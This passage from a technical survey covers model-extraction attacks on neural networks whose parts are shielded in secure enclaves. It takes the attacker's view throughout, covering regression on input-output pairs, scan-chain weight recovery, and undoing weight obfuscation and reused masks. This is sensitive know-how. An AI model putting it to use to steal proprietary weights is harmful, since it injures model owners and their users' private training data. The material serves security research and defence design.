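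*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) replaced every feed-forward block at once with cross-layer transcoders. Each transcoder neuron reads the activation at one layer and can contribute to the output of the feed-forward block at that layer and every later one. The transcoders were trained on an 18-layer model with 17 feed-forward blocks and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The loss was again squared error plus a sparsity penalty. The largest version for the 18-layer model had 10 million neurons in total and a normalised error, averaged over the layers, of about 11.5%. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million neurons and an error of about 21.7%.

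After the team replaced all 17 blocks of the smaller model and left its attention unchanged, the model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. Agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher, because the test prompts were harder than average. The team kept only those that the original got right with less than 80% confidence.

An attacker should be able to do better than these error rates suggest. On average, only 88 of the 10 million neurons were active on each token. An attacker doesn't need this sparsity and would set λ to zero.

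Dropping the penalty wouldn't help with unusual inputs. Ameisen and colleagues warn that even a transcoder with zero training error could be badly wrong on them. *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* describes a related problem in a toy model with a known mechanism, where the transcoder matched the behaviour but replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts.

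To look for such differences, Ameisen and colleagues perturbed activations in the original model and in a version of the replacement whose errors on the given prompt were corrected and whose attention patterns were frozen. One layer later, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized error of about 0.4, and the gap grew over further layers. They suspect that freezing the normalization steps explains much of the difference in the size of the responses. This kind of test matters to an attacker who wants to craft adversarial inputs, and the two models' responses matched only moderately well even though their outputs on the prompt were identical.

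### Feed-forward blocks and attention

The grafting results suggest that feed-forward blocks are a little easier to copy by regression than attention blocks. Replacing five feed-forward blocks with randomly initialized ones did far more damage than doing the same with five attention blocks, but after regression the FID was only 0.06 above the original, compared with 0.24 for attention. The two types gave nearly equal results once the team had replaced all 28 layers and fine-tuned.

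Giving the substitute the wrong form makes a bigger difference. Chandrasegaran and colleagues replaced attention with operations that take less compute, some of which let a token see only its close neighbours. Replacing attention in half of the layers worked, with FIDs between 2.65 and 2.74 after fine-tuning, but replacing it in all 28 failed, with FIDs above 75. In the original model, 15 of the 28 layers placed more than half of their attention weight on tokens within 32 positions. The other layers depend more on distant tokens, which a local operation can't reproduce however long it is trained. So an attacker doesn't need to get a feed-forward block's width right, but does need to know that a block contains attention.

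Some attention blocks hardly need copying. NVIDIA's search program removed attention entirely from some layers of Llama, even when the speed target was lenient, but never removed a feed-forward block. These choices reflect running time as well as importance, because the program was designed to make the model faster. Even so, an enclave designer gains little by shielding an attention block that the model can do without.

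Transcoders leave attention in place, and Ameisen and colleagues list substitutes for attention layers among the directions for future work.

### Why errors build up over several blocks

Replacing five attention blocks raised FID by 0.24, while replacing 28 raised it by 14.5, compared with the roughly 1.3 expected if the increase were proportional to the number of blocks. The five blocks may have been easier to replace than the rest, and FID need not grow in proportion to the underlying error, but a difference this large still needs some explanation.

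Let h be the vector entering a layer in the original model, and h + δ the vector entering the same layer after earlier replacements have introduced an error δ. The layer computes g and its replacement computes ĝ, each with a skip connection around it. The error leaving the layer is then

δ + [g(h + δ) − g(h)] + [ĝ(h + δ) − g(h + δ)]

The skip connection passes the input error δ on unchanged. The original function g would also respond differently to h + δ than to h, which may enlarge or shrink the error. The replacement adds its own error at h + δ. It trained only on inputs like h, and δ can move the input outside the region its training pairs covered.

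Suppose each of 28 replacements adds a new error of the same length. If the errors point in unrelated directions and no layer enlarges them, the total error is about 5.3 times that of one replacement. If they all point the same way, it is 28 times. If each layer also enlarges the incoming error by 10%, it is about 134 times.

Bercovich and colleagues give the same explanation for their language models. Each block learns from the original model's activations, so later blocks never learn to compensate for errors from earlier ones. Their search program nevertheless estimated a model's quality by replacing one block at a time and adding up the measured losses in quality. These estimates were good enough to rank designs, but training all the blocks together afterwards improved the models further.

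Fine-tuning repairs the build-up of error because each block then trains on the inputs it will actually receive, but it took more data than the regression did. After regressing all 28 attention blocks, Chandrasegaran and colleagues fine-tuned on the same 8,000 images, which lowered the FID only from 16.78 to 11.26. With 64,000 images it fell to 2.70, and with 128,000 to 2.49.

Older work on image networks offers a repair that needs much less data and computation. *Few Sample Knowledge Distillation for Efficient Network Compression* (2018) adds a 1×1 convolution, a linear layer that mixes channels at each position, to the end of every block of a compressed network. It fits the mixing weights by least squares to bring the block's output as close as possible to the original's. A block with 64 channels has only 4,096 of these weights, so a few images can be enough. The method works through the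 blocks in order, so each fit can correct part of the error left by the earlier ones.

*Convex Distillation* (2024) replaced the third and fourth blocks of ResNet18, each of which contains several convolutions, with substitutes fitted by regression. It then combined the substitutes freely, without further training, to test how they worked together. Some of the substitutes had a convex training problem, which has no poor local minima. Both these and ordinary substitutes worked well for the third block alone, but the convex ones did better for the fourth, especially when they were much smaller than the original.

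### What an attacker could reuse

An attacker replacing a single shielded block avoids most of the error build-up. The layers before the block are the original ones, so the replacement receives the same inputs in use as in training, and only its own error is introduced. Errors build up again if the enclave holds several separate blocks. The attacker could then use the sequential approach, training each replacement to turn the slightly wrong inputs from the previous one into the recorded correct outputs. This needs only passively observed input-output pairs, but none of these teams tested it as an attack.

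Consecutive layers are a harder case. In the grafting experiment, every block had its own input-output pairs, even when all 28 were replaced. If an enclave holds five consecutive layers, an observer sees only the first layer's input and the fifth layer's output. The closest test is another experiment by Chandrasegaran and colleagues, who rebuilt pairs of consecutive layers to run in parallel and fitted each pair as one unit. The new units started from the original weights, and after fine-tuning on 320,000 images the FID was 2.77. This leaves open whether regression from random weights works through several transformer layers at once.

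The data requirement depends on the model. For an image generator, 8,000 samples could come from about 400 generated pictures at 20 denoising steps each, although samples from the same picture resemble one another. The pictures don't have to come from the owner's training set. In a second experiment, the grafting team replaced half of the attention blocks in PixArt-Σ, a text-to-image model, with a different operation, using 12,000 images the model had generated itself. After fine-tuning, the model's score on a test of how well images match their prompts fell only from 49.75 to 47.78.

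Language models took far more data. The smallest amount used in the NVIDIA experiments was 250 million tokens per block, which a device running at 100 tokens a second would take about 29 days to process. Nobody in these studies looked for the smallest amount that works for one block of unchanged size, so the requirement may be much lower.

Fine-tuning, like task-loss matching, requires gradients from the layers after the block, so it works only if those layers run outside the enclave with readable weights. The result also depends on the training target. Bercovich and colleagues trained the assembled Nemotron-51B for about 5 billion tokens to predict the next token of ordinary text, and its MT-Bench score fell from 8.67 to 7.71 while its KL divergence from the original model rose from 0.19 to 0.31. Training it instead to match the original model's predicted probabilities cut the divergence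 to 0.10 and left the MT-Bench score at 8.68. An attacker can also train on predicted probabilities if the model returns its full output scores.

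## Attacks tested on partitioned models and exposed hardware

An attacker facing an enclave has access to less of the model than the engineers in the previous section, who had all of it. Yet most published attacks on partly shielded models do not use the shielded block's input-output pairs. They rely on the weights outside the enclave, the public model that the owner fine-tuned, or the labels that the whole model returns.

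The clearest exception is an attack on a chip with no enclave, in which Jiang, Potluri and Ho (2023, *Scalable Scan-Chain-Based Extraction of Neural Network Models*) read every layer's inputs and outputs through a debug port and solved for the weights. In the nearest test on a shielded block, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2023, *MirrorNet*) removed a network's last layer and retrained it using the true activations entering that layer, but not the ones leaving it. The table sorts these and three other attacks by the information they use. None of them needs timing or memory side channels.

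| Attack | Inputs of the hidden part | Outputs of the hidden part | Other information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jiang and colleagues, debug port | Yes, for every layer | Yes, for every layer | Architecture |
| Liu and colleagues, LeNet-5 test | Yes | No | Labelled images, weights of the other layers |
| Zhang and colleagues, partitioned models | No | No | Whole-model labels, exposed weights, public model |
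| Zhou and colleagues, Collapse | No | No | Whole-model labels, obfuscated weights, public model |
| Liu and colleagues, ArrowRevelio | No | No | Obfuscated weights, public model |

### A debug port that reveals every layer

A scan chain links a chip's internal registers so that testers can shift their contents out through a debug port. In a neural network accelerator, some of those registers hold the output of each layer. Jiang and colleagues imagine an attacker at an outside company that assembles and tests the devices. The attacker runs the network on an input, switches the chip to debug mode and reads the full output of every hidden layer. The scan chain doesn't reach the private storage that holds the weights, but the attacker knows the number of layers, their widths and the activation function. For each layer, the attacker sees what they would see if an enclave held that layer alone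 and didn't disguise its traffic.

The networks use the sigmoid, which the attacker can invert. If a neuron's output is y, its weighted sum was ln(y / (1 − y)), so an output of 0.9 means a sum of about 2.2. Each layer then becomes a linear system, which the attacker solves by least squares. One run of the network supplies an equation for every neuron in every layer, because the recorded output of one layer is also the recorded input of the next. The number of runs needed therefore depends only on the widest layer that feeds another one. For a network with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 256 and 32 neurons, and 10 outputs, 785 runs are enough to recover about 210,000 weights and biases. An earlier scan-chain attack from 2021, which isolated one weight at a time, needed 435,922 runs on the same network.

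Jiang and colleagues trained 14 such networks on handwritten digits, with up to five layers of weights, and simulated the attack in Python. Twelve copies matched their originals' accuracy to the last reported digit. Accuracy fell in the other two, from 97.06% to 96.1% and from 97.36% to 97.25%, so the paper's claim that its copies lose no accuracy is slightly too strong. The 2021 attack did about as well on networks with one hidden layer. On five of the nine deeper ones, its equation solver failed for an entire layer and the copy did no better than guessing.

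The attack also loses accuracy gradually when the attacker has too few runs. With 550 runs, most copies still reached about 90% accuracy, and only the first layer had too few equations to determine its weights. Random images from 550 runs span 550 of that layer's 785 input dimensions. The smallest weights that fit these runs keep only the part of the true weights that lies in those 550 dimensions.

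Even with enough runs, deeper layers can lack enough independent equations, because many sigmoid neurons there output values very close to 0 or 1. In a network with hidden layers of 256, 64 and 32 neurons, the recorded inputs to the third layer spanned only 46 of the 65 dimensions that a unique solution requires. Jiang and colleagues again took the smallest weights that fit. For one third-layer neuron they examined, most errors on the 10,000 test digits were below 10⁻⁹. The copy can therefore work on digits without having the original weights, much like the linear layers described earlier whose inputs fill only part of the space. They acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee fidelity, and report the copies' accuracy but not their agreement with the originals.

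The attacker chooses the inputs instead of passively observing them, feeding in random images whose pixel values are often limited to a fifth or a third of the normal range. The smaller range keeps the weighted sums where the sigmoid still curves. These inputs are much easier to produce than critical points because none of them depends on an earlier output. Recordings of ordinary digits would not have determined the first layer, because the corner pixels hardly ever change. Filtering the inputs did little to stop the attack. Smoothing the images had almost no effect, while rounding each pixel to 0 or 1 erased the dim images and forced the attacker to use the full range of pixel values, which gave less accurate copies.

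The simulation used 64-bit numbers, but edge chips often use 8-bit numbers. If a chip stored sigmoid outputs in steps of 1/256, every sum above about 6.2 would round to an output of exactly 1 and give no equation. Jiang and colleagues leave ReLU networks to future work, although the earlier method of solving for each neuron from its positive outputs should carry over directly. A larger obstacle is that the attack needs the activation between every two layers, so an enclave that held two nonlinear layers and hid the activation between them would stop it.

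### Retraining a missing last layer

Liu and colleagues wanted to show that putting only the last layers in an enclave, as DarkneTZ does, gives weak protection. They trained LeNet-5 on CIFAR-10, replaced the final dense layer with a randomly initialized one, and trained only that layer. With 1% of the dataset, the network regained its original accuracy within 20 passes over the data.

The result is plausible but weakly supported. Liu and colleagues describe it in one sentence and report no accuracy figures for the retrained network and no repeated runs. LeNet-5 reaches only 62.8% on CIFAR-10 in their other experiments, and its last layer is tiny, with 84 inputs, 10 outputs and 850 weights and biases in the standard version. If the enclave returned all ten scores, 85 independent input-output pairs would determine the layer exactly.

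Labels give the attacker much less information per image. If the 1% refers to the 50,000 training images, the attacker had 500 labels. A label for one of 10 classes carries at most 3.3 bits, so all 500 together provide at most about two bits per weight. That is too little to determine the weights with any precision, but it was apparently enough to restore the accuracy.

In *TBNet*, a later design by some of the same researchers, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) describe the full attack on a shielded block. They argue, as Li and colleagues do, that attackers who watch the block's inputs and outputs can "systematically build and train substitute layers" that do the same job. This is regression on input-output pairs, but they don't test it. Their experiments measure how well the exposed part of their design performs when an attacker uses it directly or fine-tunes it. Neither experiment uses recorded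 outputs from a shielded layer.

The argument is still reasonable because Chandrasegaran and colleagues' retrained transformer blocks worked well, although the researchers could generate as many input-output pairs as they liked.

### Starting from a public model

Zhang and colleagues ran the broadest test of partitioned models, covering the five types of split described at the start. Their attacker knows which public model the owner fine-tuned. The attack on a model's function has two steps:

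1. The attacker takes the public model and replaces its weights with the owner's wherever the untrusted side exposes them. For DarkneTZ, Serdab and SOTER, these are whole layers. For Magnitude, they are the 99% of weights outside the enclave. For ShadowNet, the attacker first uses the public model to undo the obfuscation, which recovers 95% of the obfuscated weights.
2. The attacker sends images to the protected model, collects its labels, and trains the patched-together model on them. The number of images is less than 1% of the original training set.

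The attacker starts with the public model's weights for the shielded block and improves them using only the labels that the whole model outputs. Zhang and colleagues tested each design on three image classifiers (AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG16) and four datasets, giving 12 cases per design. As a baseline, they shielded the entire model, leaving the attacker with the public model and the labels.

For classification tasks, Zhou and colleagues count such an attack as successful if the copy's accuracy is no more than five percentage points below the original's. The last column of the table below applies this criterion to Zhang and colleagues' results.

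| What the enclave protects | Copy's accuracy, VGG16 on CIFAR-100 | Average accuracy relative to the baseline | Cases within five points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 72.78% | 4.28× | 12 of 12 |
| Last layer (DarkneTZ) | 63.68% | 3.92× | 5 of 12 |
| First four layers (Serdab) | 72.19% | 4.03× | 7 of 12 |
| Largest 1% of weights (Magnitude) | 68.82% | 3.91× | 4 of 12 |
| Random 20% of layers (SOTER) | 66.06% | 3.76× | 4 of 12 |
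| Nonlinear layers, with obfuscation (ShadowNet) | 72.85% | 4.28× | 10 of 12 |
| Whole model (baseline) | 10.93% | 1.00× | 0 of 12 |

Half of the 60 copies miss the five-point mark, some by a lot, although the ratios make all five designs look almost useless. On AlexNet with CIFAR-10, the copy of the model protected by Serdab reached 63.58%, while the original scored 83.72%. The ratios are high mainly because the baseline is weak, since fewer than 500 labels for a 100-class task come to fewer than five per class.

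The small number of labels may also explain why DarkneTZ resisted the attack better here than in the LeNet-5 test, even though it shielded only the last layer in both. On VGG16 with CIFAR-100, the attacker stayed nine points short of the original model.

Serdab's results matter most for whether input-output pairs help an attacker, because a device owner can record such pairs at the shielded block's boundary. On VGG16 with CIFAR-100, pairs could hardly have helped, since the public weights plus a little training on labels had already come within 0.6 points of the original. In the AlexNet case, 20 points remained to be gained. Zhang and colleagues did not try the obvious next step of starting from the public weights and regressing on Serdab's pairs.

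They also used the copies for membership inference, where random guessing is right half the time. Against the five designs, the attack was right on average 1.16 to 1.39 times as often as random guessing. SOTER protected the training data best, while ShadowNet protected it no better than leaving the model unprotected.

### Changing the size of the shielded part

Putting more of the model in the enclave should make it harder to copy. Zhang and colleagues repeated the attacks while varying how much of the model each design shields, and measured the share of the model's arithmetic that had to run in the enclave to keep the attacker from beating the baseline. This share varied widely. For AlexNet with its deep layers shielded, it was 100% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but 39.44% on the other two datasets. The researchers found no way to predict this share without running the attack.

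These results do not show how many pairs an attacker needs for a larger block, because the attacker trained on labels throughout. None of the studies covered here varied both the size of a multi-layer shielded block and the number of recorded pairs. Jiang and colleagues came closest, varying layer widths and, for four networks, the number of runs from 100 to 1,000, but each of their blocks was a single sigmoid layer.

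### Attacks on obfuscated weights

Recent attacks on language models target the obfuscated weight matrices that the enclave sends to the GPU. Collapse, by Zhou and colleagues, attacks schemes that reorder and rescale a matrix's columns, alter a few entries or add a low-rank mask. These changes preserve most of each column's direction. Since the enclave regularly changes its keys, the attacker can record several disguised versions of the same matrix, match their columns, and use four matched versions to subtract the low-rank mask. The attacker then uses the public model to recover the original column order, and fine-tuning on labels for at most 1% of the task data corrects the remaining errors. Zhou and colleagues tested four models of 86 million to 1.54 billion weights against six obfuscation settings. All 60 copies came within three points of a reference model that started from the true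 weights, which meets the five-point criterion. Copies trained from the public model and the labels alone averaged 62.51%, against about 90% for Collapse. Each test ran only once.

Liu and colleagues' ArrowRevelio attack, from *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, needs neither labels nor queries. ArrowCloak shares one secret vector across all columns, and that vector's direction stands out in the obfuscated matrix. The attacker estimates the direction, removes it, matches the columns to the public model's and fits their scales. The rebuilt classifiers agreed with the originals on 94.39% to 99.54% of test inputs, and their accuracy differed by at most 1.59 points. Using 512 secret vectors cut agreement to 48.05% on a two-class task, about the level of guessing, but gave the enclave more work. The *Precomputed Noise* attack exploits reuse of the masks that hide activations. If an enclave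 used the same mask twice, an attacker could subtract one recording from the other and get the difference between two true activations. For a linear layer, such differences on both sides of the block would serve as input-output pairs, so reusing masks can undo the protection against regression.

### Keeping the outputs inside the enclave

An enclave can prevent an attacker from collecting input-output pairs by never releasing the shielded block's output. In MirrorNet, a full-sized network runs on the untrusted side, and a much smaller companion network runs in the enclave. Each layer of the exposed network sends one to four of its channels into the enclave, where the companion combines them with its own results. The enclave returns nothing until the end, when it adds the two networks' scores and releases only the label. The owner trains both networks together from random weights so that the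 exposed one performs poorly without its companion.

The table shows Liu and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 with four channels per layer. They measured running times on a Raspberry Pi 3, relative to the unprotected network.

| Network | Exposed part alone | Complete MirrorNet | Gap in points | Added running time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet-5 | 35.8% | 63.1% | 27.3 | 32.93% |
| VGG-7 | 73.3% | 91.9% | 18.6 | 0.99% |
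| VGG-11 | 79.7% | 92.3% | 12.6 | 0.72% |
| VGG-16 | 86.1% | 94.7% | 8.6 | 0.48% |

Larger networks incur little overhead but also get little protection. With only one channel per layer, the exposed VGG-16 alone reached 94.3% accuracy, 0.2 points below the complete system. Liu and colleagues argue that an attacker would have to retrain the exposed network from scratch. They don't test this, and it seems too optimistic, because a network that already scores 86.1% is a good starting point for fine-tuning on the labels the enclave returns.

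TBNet also sends data only into the enclave. It starts with two copies of the owner's network, one inside the enclave and one outside, and trains them together so that much of what the original learned moves to the shielded copy. It then repeatedly removes the least important channels from both copies. Finally, it restores the exposed copy to its state before the last removal, so the attacker can't infer the shielded copy's exact architecture from the exposed one.

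For VGG18 on CIFAR-10, the complete TBNet scored 90.72% and the exposed copy alone scored 69.80%. For ResNet20, the exposed copy scored 10%, no better than guessing. Liu and colleagues attribute this to its missing skip connections, which exist only in the enclave. When they let the attacker fine-tune the exposed VGG18 on the owner's entire CIFAR-100 training set, it reached 65.59%, compared with 68.37% for TBNet. This attack would meet the five-point criterion, but an attacker who already has all the training data has little need to steal the model.

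TBNet has far more overhead than MirrorNet because its shielded copy is much larger. One run of VGG18 took 1.96 seconds, about 18% less than the 2.40 seconds it took with the whole model in the enclave. TBNet cut enclave memory use by a factor of up to 2.45.

With one-way traffic, an attacker sees only the enclave's inputs and the final label, as in DarkneTZ when it returns only the top class. This rules out least squares and ordinary regression on activations, but not training on labels or chosen-input attacks that need only labels, like the one by Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues. Neither Liu paper tests an attacker who builds a substitute for the enclave's network from its recorded inputs and the labels.

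### Small private slices

Zhang and colleagues say the earlier designs are weak because the owner fine-tunes the whole model on private data before deciding what to shield, so the exposed layers carry private information too. In their design, TEESlice, the owner decides what to shield before training. The owner keeps a public model's weights unchanged as the backbone, which runs on the GPU, and adds small private layers, called slices, that go in the enclave. Only the slices learn from the private data. They start out large enough to reach the desired accuracy, and the owner then prunes them as far as a set limit on accuracy loss allows.

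The untrusted side then holds only public weights. In the same attack as before, copies of VGG16 on CIFAR-100 reached 9.78% accuracy, slightly below the 10.93% baseline with the whole model in the enclave. Across all 12 cases, the copies were on average 1.23 times as accurate as the baseline. On CIFAR-10, a copy of VGG16 reached 30.87%, about twice the baseline but far below the original's 92.95%. The paper's claim that this protects as well as shielding the whole model is therefore slightly overstated for copying. Guesses about the training data were right exactly half the time, as with a fully shielded model. Zhang and colleagues report that TEESlice provides this level of protection with less than a tenth of the earlier designs' overhead and no loss of accuracy. Li and colleagues extended the approach to language models whose owners fine-tune them with low-rank corrections.

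Small slices make the enclave faster, but an attacker could easily recover them if their traffic leaked. As calculated earlier, 4,096 independent input-output pairs determine a linear correction with 4,096 inputs, whatever its rank, and a few texts would supply that many. TEESlice's resistance to regression therefore depends on its one-time pad.
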